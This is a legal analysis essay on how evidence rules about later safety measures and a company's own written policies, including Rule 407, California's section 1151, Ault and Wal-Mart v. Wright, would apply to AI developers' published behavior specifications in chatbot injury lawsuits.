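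A company that improves its product before the plaintiff's injury gets no protection from Rule 407 in that plaintiff's case. *A Proposal to Amend Rule 407* relays Rice's argument that companies would therefore have a reason to delay a fix until somebody is hurt, a problem known as "one bite for free". It recommends excluding measures taken before an injury as well as after. Boyko and Vacca would restore the word "event" to the rule and define it to include the creation of the dangerous product. Under that definition, if a company sold a machine without a guard on January 1, any guard it added after that date would be inadmissible to prove fault, whenever the injury happened.

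Boyko and Vacca also expect jurors to treat an improvement made before an accident as a sign of reasonable care, which is a reason to worry less about the current timing. This should help a developer whose update reached the plaintiff, but it would not have helped the press manufacturer much, because the plaintiff's press had no label.

### Two users and three versions

Suppose a developer's spec initially doesn't cover delusions. In March, user A comes to harm after the model encourages his belief that he is being followed. In May, the developer publishes version 2, which adds an instruction not to reinforce such beliefs. The model still reinforces a similar belief in user B, who comes to harm in August. In October, version 3 adds that the model should suggest contacting someone the user trusts. Both users sue in federal court, and each claims that the model was defective and the developer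 was careless.

| | In A's suit (harm in March) | In B's suit (harm in August) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Open: in force at the time | Open: earlier than the harm |
| Version 2, May | Shielded: a later safety measure | Open: in force at the time |
| Version 3, October | Shielded: a later safety measure | Shielded: a later safety measure |

"Open" means only that Rule 407 does not exclude the version. The judge could still find it irrelevant or too prejudicial.

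A cannot use version 2 to argue that version 1 was defective, unless the developer disputes feasibility or one of its witnesses gives testimony that allows A to introduce it. B can use version 2 because the developer adopted it before her injury. It shows that the developer knew about the risk by May, and she can argue that the model broke the developer's own rule. The developer can answer that version 2 shows it was taking the problem seriously. B's best evidence may be whatever the developer learned between May and August about how often the model ignored the new rule.

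Rule 407's protection in A's suit therefore does not extend to suits by people hurt after the revision. A developer thinking about future lawsuits would care more about those suits than about suits by people already hurt, especially if its product is still growing.

The date a company decides on a change matters too. In Kaczmarek v. Allied Chemical (7th Circuit, 1987), a hose broke loose and sprayed a truck driver with sulfuric acid. The company had decided before the accident to replace the couplings on its hoses, but did so only afterward. Judge Richard Posner held that the rule excluded the replacement. But according to Boyko and Vacca, the jury could hear about the decision because it came before the accident. If the developer approved version 2 in February and released it in May, A could likewise point to the February approval, and the jury could easily guess that the release followed.

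If one jury heard both cases together, it would learn about version 2 for B's claim, and the judge would have to tell jurors to ignore that version when deciding A's.

### Harm that builds up over months

The example gives each user a date of harm, but many chatbot cases will not have one. A user may talk to a model from January to June and gradually become more isolated or deluded, while the developer tightens its spec in April. Whether the April revision is a later measure depends on what the court counts as the harm.

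One possible answer comes from Brady v. Zimmer, a 2015 decision by a federal trial court in New Jersey, which Weil (2015) summarizes from the defense side. The plaintiff received a hip implant in August 2006 and began to feel gradually increasing pain about six months later. Zimmer investigated complaints about the implant from December 2007 to July 2008, then suspended sales for a month while it revised its training for surgeons. The plaintiff argued that the relevant event was the later operation to replace the implant, which came after Zimmer's actions. The court chose the original operation and excluded evidence of those actions. If a court treated the first harmful conversation in January like the implant operation, it would exclude evidence of the April revision.

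Asbestos cases point the other way. Bexis cites Hassebrock v. Air & Liquid Systems (2016), in which a federal court in Washington State excluded evidence of measures taken after the plaintiff's *last* exposure. The court did not decide whether to exclude measures taken between the first and last exposures, but Rule 407 would not bar them if the last exposure is the cutoff.

Using a chatbot seems closer to asbestos exposure than to receiving a hip implant, because each conversation is a new exposure and the developer can change the model between conversations. A manufacturer cannot redesign a hip that is already inside a patient. But a court that followed the text of Rule 407 closely would ask when the "injury or harm" occurred, and with a growing delusion, some of the harm may have occurred before April and some after. The judge might then admit the revision only for the later harm, and jurors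 would find it hard to keep the two separate.

Rule 407 is simpler to apply to a death. Adam Raine died in April 2025, after months of using ChatGPT. If OpenAI had clearly tightened its self-harm rules that February, Rule 407 would probably not have excluded the change from a federal wrongful-death claim, because the change would have come before the death. A claim for what he suffered before he died would raise the same problem as the delusion.

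### Revisions that loosen a rule, and changes by others

Rule 407 covers only measures that would have made the harm less likely, so it does not apply to the removal of a safeguard, whether before or after the injury. The revisions the Raines rely on would fall outside the rule for this reason as well as because of their timing, since the family argues that those revisions made ChatGPT more dangerous.

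Rule 407 is harder to apply when a revision relaxes some safeguards and strengthens others. Suppose that after a death a developer tells its model to refuse fewer questions about suicide but to recommend a crisis line more often. A plaintiff who wants the jury to see this revision must argue that it would not have made the death less likely, which makes it hard for her to present the revision as the safer design. She could still use it to show what the company knew.

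The rule also does not usually cover changes made by someone other than the defendant. In Dixon v. International Harvester (5th Circuit, 1985), a worker sued the maker of a tractor, and the court let the jury hear that his employer had modified the tractor's cab after the accident. Courts reason that the employer had no fear that its repair would be used against it. If the judge thought the comparison relevant, the same reasoning would let a plaintiff suing OpenAI point to a stricter rule that Anthropic adopted after the injury, even if OpenAI kept its own spec private.

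Whether the rule protects changes that the government orders is less settled. The committee's reporter, the law professor who prepares its research, wrote in a memo that U.S. Courts published for the November 2021 meeting that courts have "uniformly" refused to protect them, because a company cannot be discouraged from doing what it has to do. Bexis reports the opposite for drug labels and cites Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen (6th Circuit, 2015), in which the court excluded evidence of a label change even though the Food and Drug Administration had required it. So the courts are not uniform, and a developer that tightens its spec under a regulator's order could not count on the rule's protection.

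A plaintiff might also sue for breach of contract, claiming that the published spec was a promise about how the model would behave. Federal courts are about evenly divided on whether Rule 407 applies to contract claims. In Pastor v. State Farm (7th Circuit, 2007), Posner applied it to a reworded insurance policy because not doing so would discourage companies from clarifying their contracts. The Eighth Circuit has held that the rule does not apply to contract claims. According to the U.S. Courts memo, the Third Circuit found no abuse of discretion when a trial judge applied the rule to changed language on a university's website, which is probably the closest existing case to an edited spec.

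### The fix and the explanation

A changelog usually describes both what changed and what the company discovered. Rule 407 may exclude a statement of the change, such as "The model should no longer reinforce ungrounded beliefs," but admit a statement of the discovery, such as "In testing, we found that the model often agreed with delusional users in long conversations."

Hanlon and Mirra (2006), writing for trucking lawyers, treat whether the evidence concerns a remedial measure at all as the threshold issue. Boyko and Vacca found that a slim majority of jurisdictions admit investigations and reports made after an accident. In Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics (2006), the Fifth Circuit reasoned that an investigation does not make an accident less likely, because "only the actual implemented changes make it so." The First Circuit had admitted stress tests on similar grounds in Prentiss &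 Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous (1992). Another argument for admission is that the rule's text concerns steps that would have prevented the harm if taken earlier, and nobody can investigate an accident before it happens.

A minority of courts exclude investigations along with the repairs that follow them. Massachusetts's highest court did so in Martel v. Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (1988). The court in Brady also granted Zimmer's motion to exclude both its investigation and the pause in sales. These courts have the better argument on policy. A company that expects its findings to be used in court has a reason not to investigate thoroughly, and without an investigation it may not know what to fix.

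Under the majority approach, much of what OpenAI published after Adam Raine's death would be admissible in a federal case, subject to the usual tests of relevance and prejudice. The company's statement that safety training can degrade in long conversations and the unflattering test result for GPT-4o in the GPT-5 system card are not safety measures, so a plaintiff could use both even if the stricter rules that followed were excluded. In Texas, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser that a product is defective is admissible to prove the defect (Texas Evidence, *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*).

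This gives a developer another reason to publish a new rule without its explanation, which is a narrower effect than discouraging revision. Outsiders could then see that a rule had changed but not what had gone wrong.

### Changes made for unrelated reasons

Developers revise specs for many reasons, often before they learn of a particular injury. Courts disagree about whether Rule 407 covers a measure that was not prompted by the plaintiff's injury.

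Two state courts disagreed about whether to admit evidence of safety changes made after an injury but before the defendant learned of it. In Van Gordon v. Portland General Electric (1985), a two-year-old was scalded in a hot spring where the owner's signs read only "HOT WATER". Four months later the owner put up signs warning of burns, but it did not learn of the accident for another two months. The Oregon Supreme Court admitted the new signs because they were not a response to the accident. In Doe v. Johnston (1991), a patient caught HIV from a blood transfusion in 1985. His surgeon began warning other patients about the risk in early 1986, before anyone knew this patient had the virus. The Iowa Supreme Court excluded the later warnings because it thought that using them against a doctor merely because he had acted before learning of an injury would undermine the rule's purpose.

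In the leading federal appellate case, Chlopek v. Federal Insurance (7th Circuit, 2007), the court took the broad view. A woman lost most of a toe after weeks of continuous treatment with a cooling device, and the manufacturer later added a warning against continuous use. She argued that safety concerns had not prompted the new label, but the court said the company's motive was "irrelevant".

A federal trial judge in Ohio took the narrow view in *In re Davol Inc* (2021), a test case in litigation over hernia mesh. The manufacturers wanted to exclude evidence of everything they had done after the plaintiff's surgeries, including their responses to a 2017 Food and Drug Administration audit and a study they had started because of new European regulations. The judge held that Rule 407 applies only to measures causally connected to the injury, and that neither the audit responses nor the study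 qualified. He excluded the audit responses anyway as irrelevant and prejudicial, but admitted the study to show that the companies could have done long-term testing earlier.

McQuillan, in *Limiting Limited Liability* (2022), argues that every federal court should follow *Davol*. The rule's text does not define a remedial measure, so she looks to its purpose, which is to avoid discouraging safety improvements. If a company would have made a change anyway, excluding it doesn't encourage safety improvements and deprives the jury of useful evidence. Without some required connection, which she calls "more than mere subsequence", a company could exclude a change it made ten years after the injury. She adds that the ordinary rules on relevance and prejudice would still protect defendants, as the treatment of the audit in *Davol* shows. She also worries that the present split encourages lawyers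 to shop for a favorable court.

McQuillan's approach has less appellate support than it appears to. She describes the Sixth Circuit as taking her approach, but *Davol* is a decision by one trial judge in that circuit. In a 1996 air crash case that Boyko and Vacca cite, the Sixth Circuit itself cautioned against reading new exceptions into the rule. She also relies on *Brazos River*, which concerned investigations and changes made merely to improve a product.

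Bexis, writing a few months earlier about the same rulings, objects that this requirement isn't in the rule's text. The text covers measures that would have made the harm less likely, and it doesn't mention why anyone took them. There is also a policy objection, which is that a defendant who has never heard of the plaintiff may still fear "potential liability to unknown claimants", as the Arizona Supreme Court put it in Johnson v. State (2010), quoted in *Rationale*. An AI developer with millions of users is in a similar position, because it may not know about user A but can assume that somebody like A exists.

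The most practical objection came from the rules committee, which considered adding a causal requirement to Rule 407 in 2021. Schiltz warned that judges would have to determine a corporation's subjective intent when dozens of engineers might have worked on one change or the company had adopted several changes at once. He feared three-day "minitrials" on the question. The Justice Department's representative objected to the cost of discovery, and another member noted that the reasons for a change often appear in lawyers' confidential advice. A spec revision would be an extreme case, since dozens of employees contribute text and one release can cover delusions, tone and copyright.

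The committee dropped the proposal without endorsing the broad view. Schiltz (2021) explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts already required a connection and that the members saw no reason to stop them. The disagreement therefore remains, and a developer cannot be sure which version of the rule a court will apply.

For AI safety, the broad reading seems better. Under McQuillan's reading, a developer that tightened its spec as a precaution, before hearing of any injury, would lose protection it would have kept by waiting for a complaint. A developer that acted because of the plaintiff's injury would have to prove that this was its reason, probably by handing over the internal discussions it least wants the plaintiff to read.

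## Ault v. International Harvester: the strict liability exception

Under the California evidence rule that governs Raine and the suits coordinated with it, a plaintiff cannot use a later safety measure to prove that a company was careless, but can use it to prove that its product was defective. The distinction comes from Ault, a case about a 1964 accident.

### The gear box

On November 8 of that year, Darrell Ault was a passenger in an International Harvester Scout on a canyon road near Mojave. The road was dry and the Scout was going 10 to 15 miles an hour when it went over the edge and fell 500 feet. Ault was seriously injured, and neither he nor the driver could remember the accident. The Scout's aluminum gear box had broken. Ault's experts blamed metal fatigue, and he argued that the gear box had failed on the road and sent the vehicle out of control. International Harvester maintained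 that the gear box broke on impact, and that either the driver's carelessness or a collapse of the roadway had caused the accident.

Three years later, the company began making the gear box from malleable iron, which Ault's witnesses described as stronger. The first jury could not agree on a verdict. At the second trial, Ault's lawyers repeatedly mentioned the change of metal, and the jury awarded him $700,000. International Harvester appealed, arguing that the jury should not have heard evidence of the change.

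The company relied on section 1151 of the California Evidence Code, which makes evidence of later "remedial or precautionary measures" inadmissible "to prove negligence or culpable conduct in connection with the event." The legislature enacted the section in 1965, and the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1151* (2026) matches the version applied in Ault. Section 1151 does not mention product defects or warnings, which the 1997 amendment added to Federal Rule 407.

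In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), the Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict by six votes to one. The majority began with the wording of section 1151, which it held does not cover strict liability claims because the plaintiff has to prove a defect but not negligence. International Harvester argued that selling a defective product is at least morally blameworthy and therefore "culpable". The court found this reading tenuous and thought the legislature would have chosen another phrase if it had meant to include strict liability. It gave wanton and reckless misconduct as examples of culpable conduct other than negligence.

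Those examples matter for punitive damages. The Raines accuse OpenAI of conscious disregard for the safety of young users, which is much closer to recklessness than to a product defect. Section 1151 would probably stop them from using a revision made after Adam's death to prove that accusation, even if they could use the same revision to prove that GPT-4o was defective.

### Whether a mass producer would fix the defect anyway

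Section 1151 was written to avoid discouraging repairs. The court accepted that a landowner might leave a hole in a sidewalk if filling it would help the lawsuit of a pedestrian who had already fallen in. But it thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a company making tens of thousands of units would leave a defect alone, and risk "innumerable additional lawsuits" and harm to its public image, just to keep one piece of evidence out of a trial. If the company would make the change either way, excluding the evidence saves it money without encouraging the repair.

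The court also quoted a 1972 Duke Law Journal note that identified another source of pressure. After a jury finds a product defective, someone injured by a substantially similar product may be able to use that finding in a second suit, so the manufacturer has a reason to change the product before the next injury. Both pressures apply to a large AI developer, because a model it leaves unchanged keeps reaching new users.

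Justice Clark, the lone dissenter, thought the change of metal was weak evidence. Manufacturers alter products to cut costs or increase sales, and carmakers make hundreds of changes for each new model year. Jurors who hear about only one of them may take it for an admission of fault. He believed this had happened in Ault's case, where the evidence on what broke the gear box was closely balanced. A revision to an AI behavior specification is weak evidence for the same reason, since one release can contain dozens of edits and a plaintiff suing over self-harm will show the jury the edit on that subject.

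Clark also doubted that section 1151 did much to encourage repairs. Courts could admit a repair for purposes other than proving fault, and anyone deciding whether to make one could not know what issues would come up at trial. He concluded that the real reason for the rule was that a repair is weak evidence of fault. If he was right that people can't predict the issues at trial, section 1151 gives a developer little reassurance even where it applies.

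Ten years later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit challenged the mass-producer argument more directly in *Flaminio v. Honda Motor Co., Ltd* (1984). Forrest Flaminio had crashed his Honda Gold Wing motorcycle three days after taking delivery. The front end had begun to wobble, and the crash left him a paraplegic. He wanted to show the jury two blueprints that he said proved Honda had later made the struts holding the front wheel two millimeters thicker. The trial judge excluded them, and the appeals court agreed.

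Judge Posner's opinion focuses on people a company's product has already injured. Because accidents are rare, another one may be much less likely than a suit by someone already hurt, who could make "devastating use" of any repair. He wrote that "the effects of scale are symmetrical" because a larger company has more future accidents to prevent but also more past victims who could cite the fix. He added that a manufacturer like Honda, which defends hundreds or thousands of product suits, must know the evidence rule well.

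Posner is right that the two effects grow together with scale, but they need not be equal. Suppose a model has already harmed 40 users, each with a $1 million claim and an even chance of winning. A safety revision would raise their chances to 60%, adding $4 million to the developer's expected costs. Without the revision, the model would harm another 100 people with similar claims. If the revision prevents half of those injuries, it saves the developer $25 million. The other 50 people could also cite the revision, and if it improved their chances by the same amount, they would cost the developer an extra $5 million. The revision would still save the developer $16 million overall. With ten times as many users, the costs and savings would all be ten times larger, so the revision would still save money.

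The answer changes if the developer is about to retire the model. If the developer expects only six more injuries and the revision would prevent three of them, revising saves it $1.5 million but still exposes it to the extra $4 million. The court's reasoning in *Ault* is therefore strongest for a growing product with a serious fault, and much weaker for an old model with many pending claims or for a rule that would prevent few injuries but look damning in court.

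Real figures would be better than invented ones, but nobody seems to have them. *The Aluminum Gear Box*, a commentary on the case, therefore suggests applying the ordinary test of relevance, under which the evidence would usually be admissible.

### One revision, two claims

Ault sued for negligence and breach of warranty as well as strict liability, but the court did not discuss how jurors should treat the change of metal when considering negligence. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases also combine claims. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) lists strict liability, negligence and wrongful death among their theories.

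In October 2025, OpenAI added text on delusions and emotional reliance to its Model Spec. In a California suit over an injury in August 2025, the plaintiff could offer the revision to prove that the model was defective but not that OpenAI was negligent. The judge would probably give a limiting instruction telling jurors to consider the new text only when deciding whether the model was defective.

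The risk-benefit test and negligence both depend partly on whether the company could have chosen a safer design. Posner quoted another federal appeals court's view that in design cases there is "no practical difference" between the two theories. A juror who decides from the October text that OpenAI could have sold a safer model in August will find it hard to put that conclusion aside when deciding whether OpenAI used reasonable care.

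Posner suspected that evidence of a later measure might be too prejudicial to admit when a jury is considering both negligence and strict liability claims, even with a limiting instruction. But he was not sure. Rule 407 already lets jurors hear about later measures for limited purposes, which implies that its drafters trusted jurors to follow such instructions.

The overlap is smaller under the consumer-expectations test, but the revision is also less useful there, because what OpenAI wrote in October is poor evidence of what an ordinary user expected in August.

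A developer could ask the judge to exclude the revision from the whole trial under section 352 of the Evidence Code, California's counterpart to Federal Rule 403. *The Aluminum Gear Box* cites a federal example from before the 1997 amendment, Bizzle v. McKesson (8th Circuit, 1992), in which the plaintiff brought negligence, warranty and strict liability claims over a walking cane. The appeals court accepted that recall evidence could be admissible in such a case but upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude it.

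The plaintiff could avoid the need for a limiting instruction by dropping the negligence claim, but she would then lose everything if the court decided that a chatbot is not a product. With only a negligence claim, she would be in the same position as the plaintiffs in *McIntyre v. Colonies-Pacific, LLC*, a 2014 California Court of Appeal case. After an armed robbery at a jewelry store, the owner of the shopping center hired a guard to patrol the common areas. The trial judge excluded evidence of the hiring under section 1151, and the jury found for the owner. So most plaintiffs with a plausible strict liability claim will probably keep both claims.

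Section 1151 leaves some openings even in negligence cases. Advocate Magazine's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence*, a guide for California trial lawyers, offers "several other ways" to get a later repair before a jury, such as using it to contradict a witness. Clark wanted judges to allow these uses only when the issue was important and actually disputed, and the plaintiff had no other convenient proof. International Harvester had fitted iron gear boxes to some vehicles before the accident, so Ault could have proved feasibility without mentioning the later change. A plaintiff suing an AI developer could similarly point to an older rule or a competitor's model.

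Under *Flaminio*, federal defendants can also defend a design without disputing feasibility. Honda admitted that it could reduce the wobble, but argued that doing so would worsen "weave", an instability it considered more dangerous at high speed. Posner held that arguing about this trade-off did not dispute feasibility, so the blueprints stayed out of evidence. OpenAI could likewise argue that it could have made ChatGPT refuse all conversations about suicide, but that refusals would have driven away people who needed help. In federal court, that defense should not make a later, stricter rule admissible, but a jury hearing a strict liability claim in California could learn of the rule anyway.

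### Other states and federal courts

Flaminio's suit arose under Wisconsin law. Wisconsin's evidence rule had the same wording as Rule 407, but the state's supreme court had held that it did not apply to product suits that included a strict liability claim. The Seventh Circuit applied the federal rule anyway. (Wisconsin's legislature restricted the state exception in 2011.) Two suits against OpenAI over the same deaths are proceeding in California, one in state court and one in federal court. Because of a similar difference between state and federal rules, a revision that OpenAI made after those deaths could be admissible to prove a defect in the state suit but not in the federal one.

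The states also differ from one another. Suits over chatbots mostly concern design, so the table covers later measures that a plaintiff offers to prove a design defect.

| State | Admissible to prove a design defect? |
|---|---|
| California | Yes, in a strict liability claim |
| Rhode Island | Yes |
| Iowa | No, but admissible for manufacturing defects |
| New York | No, but admissible for manufacturing defects |
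| Minnesota | No |
| Texas | No, with a separate provision for written notices of a defect |

Rhode Island goes further than California, because its rule makes later measures admissible in negligence cases too. Minnesota's rule follows the federal text, and its exclusion applies to every kind of product claim. Iowa's rule has a strict liability exception resembling *Ault*'s, but in *Scott v. Dutton-Lainson* (2009) the Iowa Supreme Court limited it to manufacturing defects, reasoning that design and warning claims now depend on whether the company acted reasonably. New York's highest court drew a similar line in *Caprara v. Chrysler* (1981) and *Cover v. Cohen* (1984).

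A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's intended design, such as a bad weld on one car. A plaintiff in Iowa or New York might argue that a model that violates its spec has departed from its intended design, so evidence of a later fix should be admissible. The developer would answer that every user had the same model, so the fault is in the design. The developer probably has the better argument, though a detailed spec supports the plaintiff's argument more than most product plans would.

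The Texas provision covers written notices to purchasers, so it would fit a letter to car owners better than a changelog. An email warning paying subscribers that a model encourages delusions might qualify. A public note that the developer has expanded its guidance on delusions probably would not, because it is not addressed to purchasers and contains no admission of a defect.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

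*Ault* does not help a plaintiff if the court decides that a chatbot is not a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that courts have traditionally hesitated to treat software as a product. The main decision on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida in 2025. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, the court rejected the company's categorical argument about software and let the strict liability design claim go ahead. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the decision, and the decision does not bind judges in California.

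OpenAI is also contesting the point in three federal suits in Florida over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It has argued that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

California's courts have considered whether software is a product mainly in cases about apps, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes their disagreement. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated social media cases in Los Angeles, held that platforms such as Instagram and YouTube are services because they are intangible and everyone uses them differently. She thought negligence law was better suited to new technology. In Neville v. Snap, a case about teenagers who bought fentanyl through Snapchat, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false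 dichotomy" and let the product liability claims continue. A third court found Facebook closer to a service. The federal judge handling the parallel social media litigation declined to classify whole platforms but accepted that specific design features could be products.

Kuhl's point about different uses seems even stronger for a chatbot, since no two users have the same conversation. SCOCAblog answers that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and that a platform's design features are the same for everyone, whatever content they see. A published spec helps plaintiffs somewhat with this argument because OpenAI's root-level rules look like part of a mass-produced design, though its adjustable defaults look more like a service that adapts to its customer.

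The feature-by-feature approach could also lead a court to treat claims within a single chatbot case differently. Parental controls and age checks resemble features of ordinary consumer goods. A rule about how to answer a grieving teenager is harder to separate from the answer, and the Raines complain about this kind of rule.

### Evidence rulings in the social media trials

The *Ault* exception was unavailable in the first Los Angeles trial because Kuhl had dismissed the product claims of the plaintiff, K.G.M., leaving no strict liability claim for the jury. Section 1151 would therefore have applied to any later safety feature that K.G.M. offered as proof of negligence. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. The damages came to $6 million, and on June 9 Kuhl refused to order a new trial, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth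 Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

Reports of the Los Angeles trials do not appear to mention any ruling on safety features that the companies added later, such as Instagram's teen accounts.

In other rulings, Kuhl largely denied YouTube's request to exclude users' complaints, since the complaints could show that the company had reason to know about the harm, according to Daily Journal's *Snap exits first teen trial while key rulings steer social media litigation* (2026). That could matter to negligence, failure to warn and punitive damages. She excluded two inflammatory complaints under section 352 because they concerned content the plaintiffs had never seen. She also allowed testimony about internal data on how people used the platforms, according to MLex's *Calif. judge draws evidentiary lines ahead of bellwether social-media trial* (2026). Therefore, even if a developer keeps a revision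 out of evidence under section 1151, the complaints that led to it may still be admitted.

Lawyers for the next plaintiff, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., asked Kuhl to reconsider strict liability. She heard arguments on March 30 and took the question under submission, according to Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim* (2026). Meta settled with the teenager in the second trial in October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reported that this left Snap as the only defendant.

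The closest ruling on later changes came from the federal litigation, where the plaintiffs wanted to exclude them. Four states that had sued Meta over harm to young users asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, before their August 2026 trial, to keep the jury from hearing about policy changes Meta had made since the suit began. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation claims under Section 230* (2026) reported that she refused because the request was too broad, but left the states free to make a narrower one. In the same set of rulings, she declined to exclude Meta's internal studies of risks on its platforms, which she considered relevant to whether the company knew its public statements were false. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that during the trial she approved a $17.1 billion deal between Meta and 29 states.

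The states presumably feared that jurors would give Meta credit for the changes. Rule 407 did little to help them, because it restricts the use of later safety measures to prove a defendant's liability, and a defendant describing its own improvements is trying to disprove liability. An AI developer might likewise want a jury to see a stricter spec as a sign of good faith. This would be risky, because if a witness praised the new rule, the plaintiff's lawyer could ask why the company did not adopt it sooner.

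## Wal-Mart v. Wright: a company's own rules as evidence

Federal Rule 407 and California's section 1151 can keep evidence of a later safety measure from the jury, but neither covers a rule the company had already adopted when the injury happened. How much a plaintiff can prove with such a rule depends on how courts treat a defendant's own written policies. Courts developed their approach mostly in cases about streetcars, police officers and wet floors.

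### The store manual

Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart in Carmel, Indiana, and sued the company for negligence. In its store manual, Wal-Mart told employees to clean up spills immediately, cordon off the area, put out safety cones and never leave a spill unattended. Both sides agreed to let the jury see the manual, but they disputed whether it applied outdoors. Current and former Wal-Mart managers gave different answers, and one changed his answer on the stand.

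The judge read the jury an instruction that Wright's side had proposed. Its first paragraph allowed jurors to consider violations of the manual along with all the other evidence. Its second paragraph described a violation as evidence of "the degree of care recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". Ordinary care means reasonable care. The jury set Wright's damages at $600,000 and found her 30% at fault, which reduced her award to $420,000.

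In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (Boehm, 2002), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial because the second paragraph of the jury instruction presented Wal-Mart's rules as evidence of what the company thought ordinary care required. A company may set itself a higher standard than the law does, or write a rule for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, Wal-Mart might have wanted clean floors to attract customers, or worried that spills would ruin merchandise.

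The court also held that Wal-Mart's opinion of ordinary care would not matter even if the manual did reflect it, because the legal standard is objective and depends on what a reasonably careful person would do. Boehm reasoned that a company that sincerely thinks it is being careful can still be negligent, and that a company that aims above reasonable care is not negligent merely because it misses its own target.

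The decision protects defendants less than this reasoning might suggest, because Wright could have shown jurors the same manual at a new trial. Wal-Mart never argued that the manual was inadmissible, and the court found no fault with the instruction's first paragraph. Wright's lawyers had based much of their case on the manual. They asked a potential juror how she would feel about breaking her own employer's rules, told the jury in their opening statement that the manual was evidence of reasonable care, and read from it again at the end. The court mentioned this only to show that the faulty instruction had probably affected the verdict.

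An Indiana appeals court applied *Wright* in a 2010 case about a medical emergency at an elementary school (Indiana Courts, 2010). The trial judge had given jurors a list of the school's alleged failures and told them that the plaintiff needed to prove only one. The appeals court objected that jurors could have found the school negligent just because it had not put together a first aid team. A plaintiff suing an AI developer might draw a similar list from a spec, with items such as failing to offer a crisis line or discourage isolation. Under *Wright*, jurors would also have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have avoided each failure.

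### Whether jurors should see the rules at all

Virginia's courts have traditionally kept a company's private rules from the jury when a plaintiff offers them to prove the standard of care. In Virginia Railway & Power Co. v. Godsey (1915), the state's highest court reasoned that the law determines what a company owes others, and that the company's own rules may require more or less than that. The usual justification for excluding the rules is that admitting them would penalize companies for being careful. The Minnesota Supreme Court objected in Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway (1898) that the more careful a business was in writing rules to protect others, the worse off it would be in court.

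A federal appeals court applied Virginia's rule to an aircraft manufacturer's internal policies in Hottle v. Beech Aircraft (1995). It treated the rule as part of Virginia's substantive law, which federal courts must follow when they decide claims under that law. An AI developer facing a negligence claim under Virginia law could therefore try to exclude its spec from evidence in state or federal court.

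Most of the authorities that Boehm collected allow jurors to see a company's rules but do not treat those rules as the legal standard. A Florida appeals court, for example, admitted them in Mayo v. Publix (1997) on condition that jurors receive "an express caution" about this distinction. New York is stricter, and its highest court wrote in Sherman v. Robinson (1992) that a plaintiff cannot use a violation of a company's rules as evidence of negligence when those rules demand more than reasonable care. This test would be difficult to apply to a chatbot because the judge would have to know what reasonable care requires before deciding whether the spec goes beyond it, and there are hardly any verdicts or settled industry practices to consult.

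California courts admit such rules as evidence. In Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles (1968), which involved a police car crash, the California Supreme Court held that the police department's safety rules were admissible. It reasoned that an organization's rules reflect an informed judgment about which precautions it can take without unduly interfering with its work. In Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol (2001), the court let jurors consider the Highway Patrol's safety manual when deciding whether an officer had been careless in stopping a car in the middle of a highway, though violating the manual was not negligence in itself. The Raines can therefore expect to show a jury the version of the Model Spec in force when Adam died, as long as the judge finds it relevant and not unduly prejudicial.

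The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, takes much the same position in its section on custom. Jurors may consider a company's departure from its own standard, but that standard does not raise the level of care the law requires.

The argument about penalizing prudence is stronger for an AI developer than it was for Wal-Mart, because a developer can train its model on a good rule and still expect the model to break it in some conversations. A store with a good rule about spills can usually avoid trouble by training and supervising its staff to follow it. But Virginia's approach deprives jurors of useful evidence. They could use a spec as evidence that the developer knew about a danger and had thought about how to respond, without treating the spec as the legal standard.

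The reasoning in *Dillenbeck* also applies less well to a spec than to a police manual. A police department that tells its drivers to slow down at intersections knows they can. A developer that tells a model to recognize mania developing over several weeks may not yet know how to make the model do it. The rule is then good evidence of what the developer wanted, but weaker evidence that a careful developer could have achieved it.

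### Firm rules, stated aims and disclaimers

The defense that a company's rule demanded more than the law did works best for ambitious rules. A developer could plausibly argue that reasonable care did not require its model to notice the early signs of mania, but not that reasonable care allowed the model to help a teenager write a suicide note.

The other defense in *Wright* was that the rule had nothing to do with safety; Wal-Mart's lawyers could suggest that the company wanted tidy floors. That defense would work for rules about tone or copyright, but it would fail for most rules about self-harm, because OpenAI publishes its reasons and has already explained that its self-harm rule exists to prevent harm.

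Wording affects how easily a plaintiff can prove a violation. Jurors comparing a chat log with the Model Spec's ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm would probably agree on whether the model broke it. They could more easily disagree about whether the model followed the February 2025 instruction to "gently encourage" users to consider seeking support when appropriate, because they would have to judge whether it was gentle enough and whether the moment was appropriate.

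But firm wording does not turn a rule into the legal standard. Wal-Mart's rule against leaving a spill unattended had no exceptions, and the court still required Wright to prove a lack of reasonable care. A softly worded passage can still hurt the developer. If a company writes that it hopes its model will avoid encouraging delusions, that shows it knew the model might encourage them.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic warn that their models do not always behave as their specs describe. In a negligence case, such a disclaimer has little bearing on whether the developer used reasonable care. That standard is objective, and a developer cannot lower it by announcing that its model may fall short, just as Wal-Mart could not have lowered it by stating in its manual that employees sometimes forget to mop. The disclaimer does support the argument that the spec sets targets, some of which exceed reasonable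 care, but it also confirms that the developer knew about the failures.

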